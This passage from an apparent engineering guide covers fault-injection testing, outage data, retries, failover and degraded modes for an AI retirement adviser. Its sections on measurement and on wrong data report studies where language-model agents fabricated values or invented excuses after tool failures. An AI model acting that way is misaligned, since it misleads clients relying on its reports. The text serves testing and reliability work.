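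Suppose a client with €100,000 says that she will take no risk. If 4% of her money were in stocks, a 30% fall in the market would cost her €1,200. At the 22% that the models recommended after the warning, it would cost her €6,600. The higher share corrects her answer if it was a slip but overrules her if she meant it, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which.

The disagreement depends on whether a client's answer to a risk question is a measurement of her attitude or an instruction. It makes sense to discount an unreliable measurement, but discounting an instruction is like buying 70 shares for a client who asked for 100 because people like her usually want fewer. Answers to risk questions are partly both. Most people have no precise percentage of stocks in mind when they tick a box, but a person who ticks "not willing to take any financial risks" has said something definite.

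Ross and Lo argue that faithfully following a client's stated answer can itself be unsuitable, because suitability depends on her capacity to take risk as well as her willingness. They are right. For example, a client who wants 90% in stocks but will need the money in six years may be unable to bear the losses, and EU rules require the firm to take that into account even if she repeats her wish. But a client who could afford losses and does not want to risk them has no obligation to do so.

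A provider can build this difference into the rules. The client's capacity for risk and her confirmed willingness to take it each set an upper limit on the stock share, and the recommendation must not exceed the lower one. The service may then discount her answer only before she has confirmed it. If a client with thirty years until retirement confirms that she wants no risk, the service can show her how much less her savings might grow and ask whether she still wants the cautious portfolio. If that portfolio cannot meet her stated goals, the service should tell her so and refer her to a human adviser instead of quietly adding stocks.

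## Testing the system under outages and missing data

The consistency tests compare answers from a fully working service. A resilience test deliberately breaks part of the service, for instance by cutting off the retirement adviser's interest-rate feed, and records what the client then receives. Engineers call this fault injection. Testing disconnections alone is not enough, because the faults that do the most damage to advice often produce no error message.

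### Listing what can fail

The tester first lists everything the service depends on, then the ways each dependency can fail. Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis for this, an established engineering method that records the causes of each possible failure, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that would limit the harm. In most cases, a dependency fails in one of five ways: it is absent, late, stale (it returns an old value), corrupted (the value is wrong or incomplete) or overloaded.

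For each fault, the tester writes down in advance what the client should see. The table gives one example for each of six dependencies of the retirement adviser.

| Dependency | Fault | How the tester injects it | What the client should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed | absent | refuse the connection | a notice that current prices are missing, and no fund recommendation |
| Interest-rate feed | stale | return last month's rate with a normal success code | the date of the rate, or no recommendation that depends on it |
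| Document store | corrupted | return only half of the relevant extracts | a statement that the guidance is incomplete |
| Client record | corrupted | delete the entry for debts | a question about her debts |
| Language model | overloaded | reject nine requests in ten | a recommendation or a clear refusal within 30 seconds |
| Referral to a human adviser | late | leave the request unanswered for a day | the time by which somebody will call her |

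*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, records whether retrying can fix each fault. Retrying can work after a brief timeout, but not when the data are stale, because the second request returns the same old value.

The list should separate what the service needs to run from what its developers need to maintain it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a register of AI outages with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at an AI provider, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, but programs already in use kept trading. An adviser whose developers write code with an AI tool would also keep running during that tool's outage, though urgent corrections might be delayed.

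### Injecting the faults

Software placed between the adviser and its dependencies can intercept each response and delay, remove or replace it. The tester runs the same clients through a test copy of the service, first without the fault and then with it, before removing the fault to observe the recovery. When the tester compares two versions of the adviser, the faults must occur at the same points in both. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) makes this possible with written fault plans that replay exactly from a fixed seed.

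A planned fault may never take effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planned 2,100 runs in which an agent's files, databases or web services would fail. In 118 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. A fault that truncates data was applied in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84, in some cases because the result had only one row. The researchers included such runs, which probably makes the agents look more resilient than they are. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a suitable check, which compares each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input and confirms that the fault left a recognisable trace.

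Testers also need to repeat the fault-free runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% after a timeout. A tester who expected perfect agreement would have blamed the timeout for a 40-point drop in agreement, when nearly all of it was ordinary variation between runs.

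A stated fault rate can also mislead, because two advisers tested at the same rate may have very different chances of meeting a fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the fault probability to every eligible call. At 10% per call, a request that needs one call has a 10% chance of meeting a fault, while a request that needs five has a 41% chance.

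A system with six dependencies, each of which can fail in five ways, has 30 single faults and 375 pairs of faults on different dependencies. Nobody will test every pair, so the tester should choose pairs with a common cause. For example, a market crash may delay prices and also lead anxious clients to overload the language model.

### Why silent faults are worse for advice

In a silent failure, the client still gets an answer that looks normal, and the error can grow as it passes through the system, as *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) points out. For example, a database that returns only the first 100 entries has a minor limitation, but if the language model treats those entries as the full list and concludes that the client has no other savings, she gets wrong advice.

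Suppose an advisory system handles 100,000 requests a month. A four-hour outage blocks about 560 of them, and the affected clients know they received no advice. A silent fault that corrupts 1% of answers for a month affects 1,000 clients, who may act on the bad advice. An outage can still do serious harm when a decision cannot wait, as in an emergency department or a control room, but the nurse or operator at least knows to rely on their own judgment.

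### What to measure

Five measures describe most of what matters:

- Retained accuracy is accuracy under the fault divided by normal accuracy. If 90% of recommendations are suitable normally and 72% without the interest-rate feed, it is 0.80.
- The disclosure rate is the share of injected faults that the service reports to the client.
- Time to detect runs from the start of the fault until a monitor or a person notices it.
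- Time to recover runs from the start of the fault until performance is back within its tolerance.
- The lost area is the gap between normal and actual performance, added up over time.

Retained accuracy does not distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer, so Kaynar and colleagues grade each run as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct in similar shares of faulted runs (67.6% and 62.9%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%.

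Test results should include both the disclosure rate and the share of sound requests that trigger a warning. The models in Kraishan's study reported a problem in 58.8% of trials where a call returned a plausible but wrong value, and in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded. If an adviser had these rates and 200 of every 10,000 requests contained such a fault, it would flag about 118 of the faulty requests and 2,630 of the sound ones. Only about one warning in 23 would be genuine, so clients would soon ignore them all.

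### A worked example from the power grid

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) defines measures of this kind for an AI agent that recommends how to relieve overloaded power lines. In the intended use, a human dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation. The researchers alter the measurements the agent receives but not the simulated grid, so the right action stays the same.

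Their measures of robustness include the total reward lost, the number of recommended actions that change, how similar the new actions are to the old ones, and how long the grid survives. The reward is the agent's score at each five-minute step. For resilience, they measure the degradation time, from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and the restorative time, from there to the highest later reward. They also calculate the area between the normal and disturbed reward curves. In one example, performance fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over about 110 steps (9 hours).

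The same calculations apply to two financial advisers that each serve 1,000 clients an hour and normally give suitable advice to 90% of them. A fault starts at hour 0, and the table shows the percentage of recommendations that were suitable.

| | Hour 0 | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 90 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Adviser B | 90 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

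Adviser A's losses are 0, 20, 40, 30, 10 and 0 points. The trapezoidal rule averages the losses at the start and end of each hour and adds up the averages:

10 + 30 + 35 + 20 + 5 = 100 point-hours.

With 1,000 clients an hour, one point-hour equals ten clients, so the fault causes about 1,000 extra unsuitable recommendations. Adviser B loses 135 point-hours by hour 5 and another 30 every hour after that.

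Both advisers have a degradation time of two hours. Adviser A then takes three hours to reach its highest later value and Adviser B takes one, so B has the shorter restorative time even though it never returns to normal. Tjhay and colleagues also report the highest reward reached, which would show this problem, but readers would miss it if a provider published only the times. It is safer to count an advisory service as recovered only once its performance is back within the tolerance and stays there.

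The researchers tested a published agent on a small simulated grid and averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps. Under random faults such as missing measurements, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time in most settings. Under an attacker that had learned when and how to interfere, both fell below 30% of normal. Yet the agent had its shortest average degradation time and fewest degradations per 1,000 steps under this attacker, presumably because the grid failed so early. Resilience figures like these are therefore hard to interpret without the survival time.

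That result is also a reason to test hostile input separately, because a good result under random faults doesn't show how much damage an attacker can do. Hostile input may come from the user, from retrieved documents or from the service's memory of earlier conversations. People with security experience should test all three routes before release and after every major change, and the provider should treat each successful attack as a defect to repair, not as one failure in a sample.

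### How often AI services fail

Wu's register combines 8,189 reports from status pages and other sources into 5,868 incidents at 30 providers. Counting reports would overstate the number of incidents, since one outage of the Chinese model Kimi on 10 July 2026 produced 35 hourly tickets. Between January 2025 and October 2026, the 17 companies that build their own models had 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and one day. OpenAI had 175 of these, totaling 887 hours, and Anthropic had 303, totaling 838 hours.

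An adviser that relied on one of these two companies would thus have faced roughly eight or fourteen disruptions a month, depending on the company, lasting 5% to 6% of the time in total. A disruption may affect only a single model or interface, so the companies' services were not necessarily completely down for that long. A company that reports small problems diligently will also look worse than one that doesn't. The figures exclude disruptions shorter than an hour. Vendors left out the cause in 95% of their status reports. When they gave one, the most common causes were a failure at a cloud company they depended on (27%), a deployment or configuration change (20%) and too little capacity (19%).

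Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving systems from April to June 2025. Automatic monitoring caught 74% of them before a customer reported them. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, mostly as timeouts or exhausted resources. A quarter of the April incidents took more than about 32 hours from start to resolution, and a quarter of the May incidents took more than about 49 hours.

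The retirement adviser's requirement sheet allows four hours for recovery. The comparison is somewhat unfair because engineers watched nearly half of these incidents without intervening, so some may have had little effect by the time someone closed them. Still, a provider can't promise to recover within four hours if it has to wait for a supplier with this record.

Heavy demand causes the most familiar kind of visible outage. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a case in which bursts of requests to vision and reasoning models, some with unusually demanding settings, used up the available processors, and customers received errors and timeouts. Availability stabilised after the engineers capped the number of waiting requests and slowed the heaviest users. Financial advisers face such bursts when markets fall. On 5 February 2018, when the Dow Jones lost 4.6%, clients of the American robo-advisers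 Betterment and Wealthfront had trouble reaching the companies' websites. A load test based on an average day would not have reproduced that day's demand.

### What language models do when the data are wrong

Three 2026 experiments compare visible faults with silent ones. Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks, such as trading and booking travel, and introduced one fault in each trial. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking it for values such as a bank balance or a blood test result when the tool had nothing usable to return. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or invented an excuse, such as a privacy policy.

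| Experiment | What it counts | Visible fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues, 2,100 runs | fabricated answers | 15.3% when the system denied access | 38.3% when it returned partial data |
| Kraishan, 1,920 trials | faults the model did not treat as a problem | 8.7% with an error message | 41.2% with a plausible wrong value |
| Sethi and colleagues, 688 questions | dishonest answers | 0.0% with an error status | 3.5% to 45.3% with a success status, depending on the fault |

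Because the experiments differ in their tasks, models and definitions, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single percentage. Their shared finding may also explain why the models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests performed so well when tools failed, if most of those failures came with an error message.

Incomplete data gave the worst results in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment and nearly the best in Sethi and colleagues'. Sethi and colleagues cut responses off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing, and only 3.5% of answers were dishonest. Kaynar and colleagues' agents received only some of a table's rows, which could still be summed, and one agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agents retried the affected call at most once. Incomplete data are most dangerous when enough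 remains to calculate an answer, as when a client's record lists two of her three pensions.

Sethi and colleagues' highest figure, 45.3%, is for values that the tool replaced with the word "REDACTED". This rate overstates the number of people misled, because their definition also counts answers that pass the damaged value on, and a client who reads that her balance is "REDACTED" will know that something is wrong. The 18.6% for stale data is more worrying, because an old balance looks like a current one.

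Kraishan's altered numbers were off by 20% to 60%, and a smaller error, such as an interest rate that is wrong by a tenth, would probably escape notice more often. Corrupted values hardly changed whether the agent completed its task. In 60.4% of those trials it reached the same end state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. But the end state covers only what the agent did to its environment, not what it told the user, which is all an adviser produces.

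Reasoning models were no safer in Kraishan's experiment. Compared with ordinary models from the same families, they noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plan 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in how often they recovered. Kaynar and colleagues, however, found that fabrication rose by 8.3 points when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning. These results are compatible because Kraishan compared different models, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning. Neither result supports using a reasoning model in place of fault tests.

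A general instruction to be careful achieved little. When Kraishan told two models to check every result, their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sethi and colleagues instead required the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. However, their damaged values were mostly recognisable on inspection. The service can't recognise a plausible wrong number by inspection alone, so it needs something to compare the number with.

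*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a guard that checks data for consistency. For example, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total, so a mismatch reveals a fault. At a fault rate of 25%, the guard answered 67% of tasks and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 25% without a guard. The guard reduces errors by withholding answers, so an advisory system with the same answer rate would leave a third of its clients without a recommendation.

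The systems in these experiments had to supply facts or complete tasks. Advice is harder to check, because a recommendation of 60% in stocks doesn't show the figures behind it, so the client can't see that one was missing. A tester can check for this by deleting one entry at a time, such as a debt or a second pension, from complete client records and comparing the new recommendation with the one based on the full record. The tester then counts the cases in which the advice changes by more than the tolerance and the client receives neither a warning nor a question. If the advice stays the same, the deletion may be harmless, or the adviser may never have used the entry.

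### A month of worse answers

Silent faults also occur in the services that supply the models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of serious incidents, the service returned invalid answers without reporting an error. Some had physical causes, such as worn-out processors that produced gibberish. People reported 38.3% of all incidents in generative AI services before any monitor detected them, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

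*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes three overlapping infrastructure faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September while the service kept running. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how traffic was distributed raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third could make the software drop the most probable token when choosing the next one.

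Anthropic's engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Users had complained, but the company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small test could also miss the fault by chance. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, 100 test questions a day have only a 55% chance of including at least one, and that one may still get a reasonable answer. In practice the requests were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A single test account could therefore have missed the fault for days while some users met it repeatedly.

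An advisory provider can rehearse such an episode by having a tester secretly divert 1% of requests in the test copy to a weaker model, then 5%, then 20%, without slowing the service or causing errors. The tester measures how long the monitoring team takes to notice. A provider that has only rehearsed complete outages has no evidence of how quickly it would detect this kind of fault.

### Replaying a market crisis

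Testers can replay an old market crash using recorded data. The tester loads the prices, interest rates and documents available in, for example, mid-February 2020, then releases later data in their original order, so that the adviser never sees information before it became available. Simulated clients log in far more often than usual, and the tester delays some prices and rejects some requests. The score depends on whether the advice suited each client given what anyone could have known at the time, regardless of whether the client would later have made money.

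Unlike older portfolio software, a language model trained after 2020 has been trained on data showing how that crash ended, and it may tell clients to hold their shares because it recognises the date. The tester can shift the dates, rename the funds and rescale the prices, then compare the advice with what the model gives on the original data. A large difference means that the model was using hindsight. A small difference is weaker evidence that it was not, because the model may still recognise the shape of the fall.

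Replays cover only the kinds of crisis that have already happened. In late 2008 and early 2020, American government bonds gained value overall while shares fell, so an adviser that moved cautious clients into bonds would have done well in both replays. In 2022, interest rates rose quickly and bonds fell along with shares. A provider whose adviser had passed every earlier replay would have had no evidence of how it would behave that year.

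The number of past crises is also small. By the formula for tests without a failure, an adviser that passes replays of five crises still has a 95% upper bound of 45% on its failure rate, assuming that the next crisis comes from the same population as those five. The tester can add invented scenarios, such as a simultaneous fall in shares and bonds during a week-long outage of the language model, but these cover only what the tester can imagine. The resilience claim should therefore list the crises and scenarios that the adviser has passed, rather than cover market crashes in general.

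## Keeping a useful service running during a failure

After fault tests show what clients receive when something breaks, the provider has to decide what they should receive. Suppose the retirement adviser sends a client's question to its language model and gets no reply. The provider has to set how long the service waits and whether it tries again. The service can then look for an answer from a second supplier, stored data or a fixed rule. If none of these is good enough, it can answer part of the question, pass the client to a person or refuse. The requirement sheet allows 30 seconds for the client to get either an answer or a clear refusal.

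### Waiting and trying again

A timeout is the longest the service will wait for a reply. Without one, requests to a failed supplier pile up and use memory and connections that other clients need. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends basing the limit on how long healthy replies take. Engineers who accept cutting off one healthy request in 1,000 would set it at the 99.9th percentile of normal response times. If the limit is too short, the service discards good answers and requests them again, and the extra load can turn a slight slowdown into a complete outage.

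Time limits are hard to set for language models because their response times vary so much. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, sent requests to a backup model while 100 conversations were running at once. The median response took 4.3 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 18 seconds. A 15-second limit would leave the adviser time for a second attempt, but at these speeds it would also cut off more than 5% of requests that would have succeeded.

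If the model streams its answer token by token, the service can give up when tokens stop arriving, however long the full answer takes. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests at Microsoft that timed out for the customer even though the servers eventually finished the work. After engineers introduced streaming and related changes, one customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month, though other causes may have contributed to the drop. An adviser should also hold back the streamed text until it has checked the whole recommendation against its rules. Otherwise a client could read "move everything into stocks" before the check blocks it.

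Retrying works well for brief faults and badly for overload. Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of a request that passes through five layers of software, each of which makes three attempts. If the database at the bottom starts to fail under load, it receives 3⁵ = 243 times as many queries. Retrying at only one layer avoids this multiplication. The delay should also grow after each failure and include a random part, known as jitter, so that clients who failed together do not all return together. Pandey and Singh used

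wait = min(30, 2^a + r) seconds,

where a is the number of earlier retries and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The first four waits are then 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 8–9 seconds, which would use up more than half of the adviser's 30 seconds.

Pandey and Singh adopted this formula after an accident. In an early test, 100 conversations switched at once to a backup that accepted only 15 requests a minute. The rejected requests all returned together every two seconds until the researchers' own software crashed. Growing, random delays, which they call "necessary and sufficient" to solve the problem, stop these synchronised waves but add no capacity. At 15 requests a minute, the last of 100 clients would still wait about six minutes. Pandey and Singh used a different backup for their published results. An adviser needs to reserve enough capacity at its backup supplier before a failure, and the provider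 pays for that capacity even if it never needs it.

A retry quota directly limits the extra load from retries. The service starts with a store of tokens and uses one for each retry. Once they run out, it can retry only at a slow fixed rate. Amazon Web Services' (AWS's) *Retry behavior* lists a quota as part of the default mode in its software kits. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also recommends limiting the number of attempts or the total time, because a backlog of retries can keep a system failing after the original fault has gone.

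A request that times out may still have succeeded. Looking up a price twice is harmless, but repeating a request to buy a fund may buy it twice, unless each order has a unique number that lets the receiving system recognise the repeat. Repeating a request for advice is less serious, but the first answer may arrive late and contradict the second. The service should keep the answer it has already shown the client and discard the other.

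### When to stop calling

A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing supplier. It might trip when half of the last 20 calls have failed, then reject new calls immediately for 30 seconds before letting one through as a trial. Clients no longer wait for a supplier that is down, and the supplier receives fewer calls while it recovers.

However, a circuit breaker also rejects calls that would have worked. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes a database split into three parts by customers' names. If the part for A to H is overloaded, a breaker that trips also cuts off everyone from I to Z, and one that does not trip does not help. Similarly, a language model may fail only on long inputs. The provider can use a separate breaker for each model and type of request, but each breaker then has fewer calls from which to detect a failure.

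Engineers disagree about whether to use circuit breakers. The Amazon Builders' Library prefers retry quotas, because a breaker adds a second mode of operation that is difficult to test and can delay recovery. *FailureAtlas* (2026), Pandey and Singh's catalogue of faults in the gateways that route requests between model suppliers, recommends a breaker across the whole gateway to prevent thousands of requests that will fail anyway from queuing up. For the retirement adviser, a breaker is most useful if there is another source of answers, because clients then reach that source at once instead of after a 15-second timeout. A breaker that counts error messages will not react to a supplier that returns bad answers with a success code.

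### Switching to a second supplier

A second model supplier protects a service if the first one fails, but the conversation can be lost in the switch. Pandey and Singh put a fact in the first message of each of 150 conversations and asked about it in the last, just as the first supplier failed. Over five rounds, the backup recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and left out a detail, such as the day in a date, in the other six. When it received only the last message, it never recalled the fact.

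The zero result follows from the experiment's design, since no model could recall a fact it never received. Pandey and Singh, who work for a gateway vendor, say that existing gateways discard the history in this way. But they also say that two of the best-known gateways send the same request to the second supplier, and such a request normally contains the full conversation. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real services lose the history. The risk of losing it is clearest where only the failed supplier has stored it.

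Forwarding the conversation history to a backup can also mix up users' conversations. In an early version of the test software, simultaneous conversations shared one store. At 100 conversations, the recall rate fell to about 28% because the backup received fragments of other people's conversations, yet the software reported success every time. In a financial service, this fault would expose clients' private information and produce wrong advice.

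Even with the right history, the second model may recommend a different stock share. Leaving the calculation to ordinary code greatly reduces that problem.

### How much downtime redundancy removes

Suppose every request needs five components, each available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. All five are working 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), so the service is down for about 44 hours a year. If two model suppliers are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for only about 0.2 hours a year (0.005² × 8,760).

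This second result depends almost entirely on independence. Let u be the share of time each supplier is down, and β the share of that downtime that comes from a common cause. Both are then down for a share of time

U = βu + ((1 − β)u)².

With u = 0.005 and β = 0.1, U is 0.0005 + 0.00002, or about 4.6 hours a year. Sharing a tenth of the failures makes the joint downtime about 21 times as long as it would be if all failures were independent. A third supplier exposed to the same common cause would cut joint downtime by only about ten minutes a year, so the provider gains more by removing shared causes.

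Actual suppliers have done worse than 99.5%. According to the incident register described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic each had disruptions 5% to 6% of the time. At 5%, the formula gives 22 hours a year when both are disrupted if their failures are independent, and 62 hours if a tenth of the failures are shared. These figures are probably too high for a service that needs only one model from each company, because many disruptions affect only some of a company's models.

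Two suppliers may not fail independently, for several reasons. They may rent servers from the same cloud company, and failures there were the most common stated cause in the register. Chen and colleagues likewise found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Buying one model through two clouds avoids a shared host, but a faulty update to the model can affect both routes. A failure at one supplier also increases demand on its competitors as customers move to them. Notebookcheck (2026) warns consumers that a second subscription helps only if the two services have different foundations. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

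Outage records nonetheless suggest that a second supplier often helps. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of American users' complaints about four AI apps. Days on which an app received more than ten times its median number of complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and the other three apps for 12 in total, so on at least 27 of Claude's 39 days, none of the others passed that threshold. Complaints are a rough measure, and growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise.

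A different service from the same supplier may be enough as a backup. About 96% of the serious Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected a single endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a model. Yet engineers resolved only seven of the 156 incidents by rerouting traffic. How well such a backup works also varies between suppliers. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) compared eight services from three suppliers and found that OpenAI's services isolated failures better than Anthropic's. Both companies have changed their systems since then, so a provider should check recent outage dates before relying on a backup from the same supplier.

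The gateway that switches between suppliers can also fail. If it is available 99.9% of the time, it adds almost nine hours of downtime a year, far more than the 0.2 hours in the ideal calculation. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in how the open-source gateway LiteLLM limited the number of requests running at once. When a supplier failed, which is the situation a gateway is supposed to handle, LiteLLM did not always subtract the failed request from its count of running requests. The count eventually reached the limit, and LiteLLM then refused every new request under the affected access key, even though none was running.

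Redundancy also protects only the component that the provider duplicates. Even if the model never failed, the other four components would cause 35 hours of downtime a year. It may be cheaper to make some components optional. If the adviser can give useful advice for a while without live prices or live interest rates, only three of the five components have to work, and the expected downtime falls from 44 hours a year to 26.

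### Using the last good value

The simplest way to make a data feed optional is to store its last value, with a date and an expiry time. Without the expiry time, the system can keep using an outdated value without anyone noticing.

The right expiry time depends on how the service uses the value. Suppose a client has €60,000 in stocks and €40,000 in bonds. If stocks fall by 10% and bonds stay flat, stocks make up 57.4% of her savings, while the old prices still imply 60%. The error exceeds the five-point tolerance only once stocks have fallen by about 18.5%. If prices typically move by 1% a day and the daily moves are independent, the typical move over n days is √n%. A fall three times that size reaches 18.5% after about 38 trading days. If prices typically move by 4% a day, as in a severe crisis, it takes less than three days. The service can therefore use old prices to recommend a stock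 share for weeks in a calm market, but only for a day or two in a crash. It needs a much fresher price to tell the client how many fund units to buy.

A service can come to depend on its stored data. An AWS article on caches, which are stores of recently used data, describes how engineers shrink the database behind a successful cache because so few queries reach the database. If the cache then fails, the full traffic hits a database that can no longer handle it. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* recounts such a failure from about 2001. Web servers looked up delivery times in a cache and queried the database directly if the cache was down. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have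 lost the delivery times.

Amazon prefers to send data to each server in advance. The adviser could copy interest rates to every server each hour and always read the local copy. If the feed stops, the servers keep working as before until the copy expires, without switching to an untested procedure.

### A simpler model or a fixed rule

If no supplier responds, the service can use a small language model on its own computers. According to Notebookcheck, such models now fit on ordinary devices and remain available when a supplier is unreachable, though they do not match the quality of large cloud models. The retirement adviser may not need one. If code already calculates the stock share, a form can collect the client's facts and prepared text can explain the result. The client can't have a conversation or describe an unusual situation, but the code uses the same formula.

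Amazon argues against nearly all fallbacks of this kind. Engineers rarely run them and find them hard to test, so a bug can stay hidden for years and appear only when something else has already gone wrong. The company says improving the main system usually helps more. If a fallback is essential, Amazon recommends running it constantly alongside the main system. The adviser could do this by offering the form to every client every day. Its engineers could also enter the facts from some ordinary conversations into the form and check that the two results agree.

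Amazon's argument is strongest where the user can wait. A client choosing how much to hold in stocks for the next thirty years loses little if the service is closed for an afternoon, so the provider does not need a backup that may not work. An emergency department or a power-grid control room cannot close, so its staff need a manual procedure, even an imperfect one. They also need to practise it regularly, or it will have the same hidden faults as untested code.

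### Saying less, handing over and refusing

A restricted answer contains only the parts that do not depend on the missing data. Without fund prices, for example, the adviser can still explain the pension contribution limit. To do this safely, the provider has to record which data each type of recommendation uses. If that record is wrong, the service will give advice that it should have withheld. The client may also mistake part of the advice for all of it, so the service should tell them what is missing.

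Handing clients over to human advisers protects those with urgent or unusual cases, but staff can handle only a few at a time. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 requests a month, a four-hour outage affects about 560 requests. At 20 minutes each, these requests would take 187 hours, or more than two working days for ten advisers. The service should ask about deadlines and refer the urgent cases first. It should also give the human adviser the conversation so far, and tell her what has failed, because she may be looking at the same outdated price.

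Refusing to advise prevents bad advice, but it can still do harm if the client takes it as advice to do nothing, misses the last day for a tax-free contribution, or asks a general chatbot instead. A useful refusal makes clear that the problem is with the service, not her plan, and includes when to return and whom to call if she has a deadline.

### Advice with a missing fact

Sometimes every component works but the client's record lacks her income or debts. The service can fill in a likely value, ask her, or calculate the advice for both ends of the plausible range. All three require the database to distinguish "no debts" from "debts unknown", because the service cannot detect a missing value that is stored as zero.

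Suppose the service doesn't know a client's income. It runs its formula with the lowest and highest plausible incomes and gets recommended stock shares of 52% and 55%. It can recommend 53.5%, which is at most 1.5 points from the figure it would give if it knew her income, and mention the assumption. Her debts are also unknown, but the plausible values move the stock share from 10% to 60%, so the service should ask about those first.

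Filling in an average would hide this difference. If half of similar clients have no debts and the other half have large ones, the average might produce a stock share of 35%, which is 25 percentage points off for every client. Clients who leave the question blank may also have more debt than those who answer it.

Defaulting to the cautious end of the range can also harm the client. Suppose she has €100,000 and the service recommends 10% in stocks when 60% is right. If stocks return three percentage points a year more than her other holdings, the error costs her about €1,500 a year. If she instead has large debts, so that 10% is right, and the service recommends 60%, a 30% fall in stocks costs her €15,000 more than it would have at 10%. If she does not know what she owes, the service can give her both percentages and explain how her debts affect which is right, or refer her to a human adviser.

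| Method | Suitable when | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a likely value | the fact hardly affects the advice | the client may never learn of the guess | the guess enters her record as a fact |
| Ask the client | the fact could change the advice and she knows it | her time, and some clients will give up | she guesses, or misunderstands the question |
| Calculate both ends | the service has a formula and a defensible range | extra calculations | the range is too narrow, or the advice peaks inside it |

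Checking only the two extreme values of a missing fact works if the advice moves in one direction as the fact changes. A means-tested benefit could make the right stock share rise with income and then fall, so the code should also try values in between. When several facts are missing, the code has to vary them together, because two that don't change the advice separately may change it in combination. Testing every combination of two extreme values takes eight calculations for three facts and 1,024 for ten. Even 1,024 is trivial for a formula, but slow and expensive for a language model. A language model's answers would also vary from run to run, which would widen the range.

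A narrow range may not satisfy the law. EU rules prohibit a firm from recommending investments if it has not obtained the information it needs to judge suitability. They require details of income and regular commitments "where relevant". The calculation can help show whether income is relevant to a particular recommendation, but a supervisor may still not accept it as a reason for not asking.

### Degraded modes for the retirement adviser

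A degraded mode fixes these choices in advance, so that nobody has to improvise them during an outage. The table gives an illustrative set.

| What is missing | What the service still does | What it withholds | What the client reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price feed | recommends a stock share from stored prices until they expire | fund choices and purchase amounts | "We can't get current fund prices. Your stock share is based on Tuesday's closing prices. We will recommend funds when new prices arrive." |
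| Client record | explains general rules, such as contribution limits | all personal recommendations | "We can't open your record, so we can't give you personal advice right now. If you have a deadline this week, an adviser can call you by 5 p.m. today." |
| Language model, from both suppliers | calculates a stock share from a form and explains it in prepared text | conversation and advice on unusual cases | "Our chat is not working. You can answer the same questions on a form. If your situation doesn't fit the form, you can book a call." |

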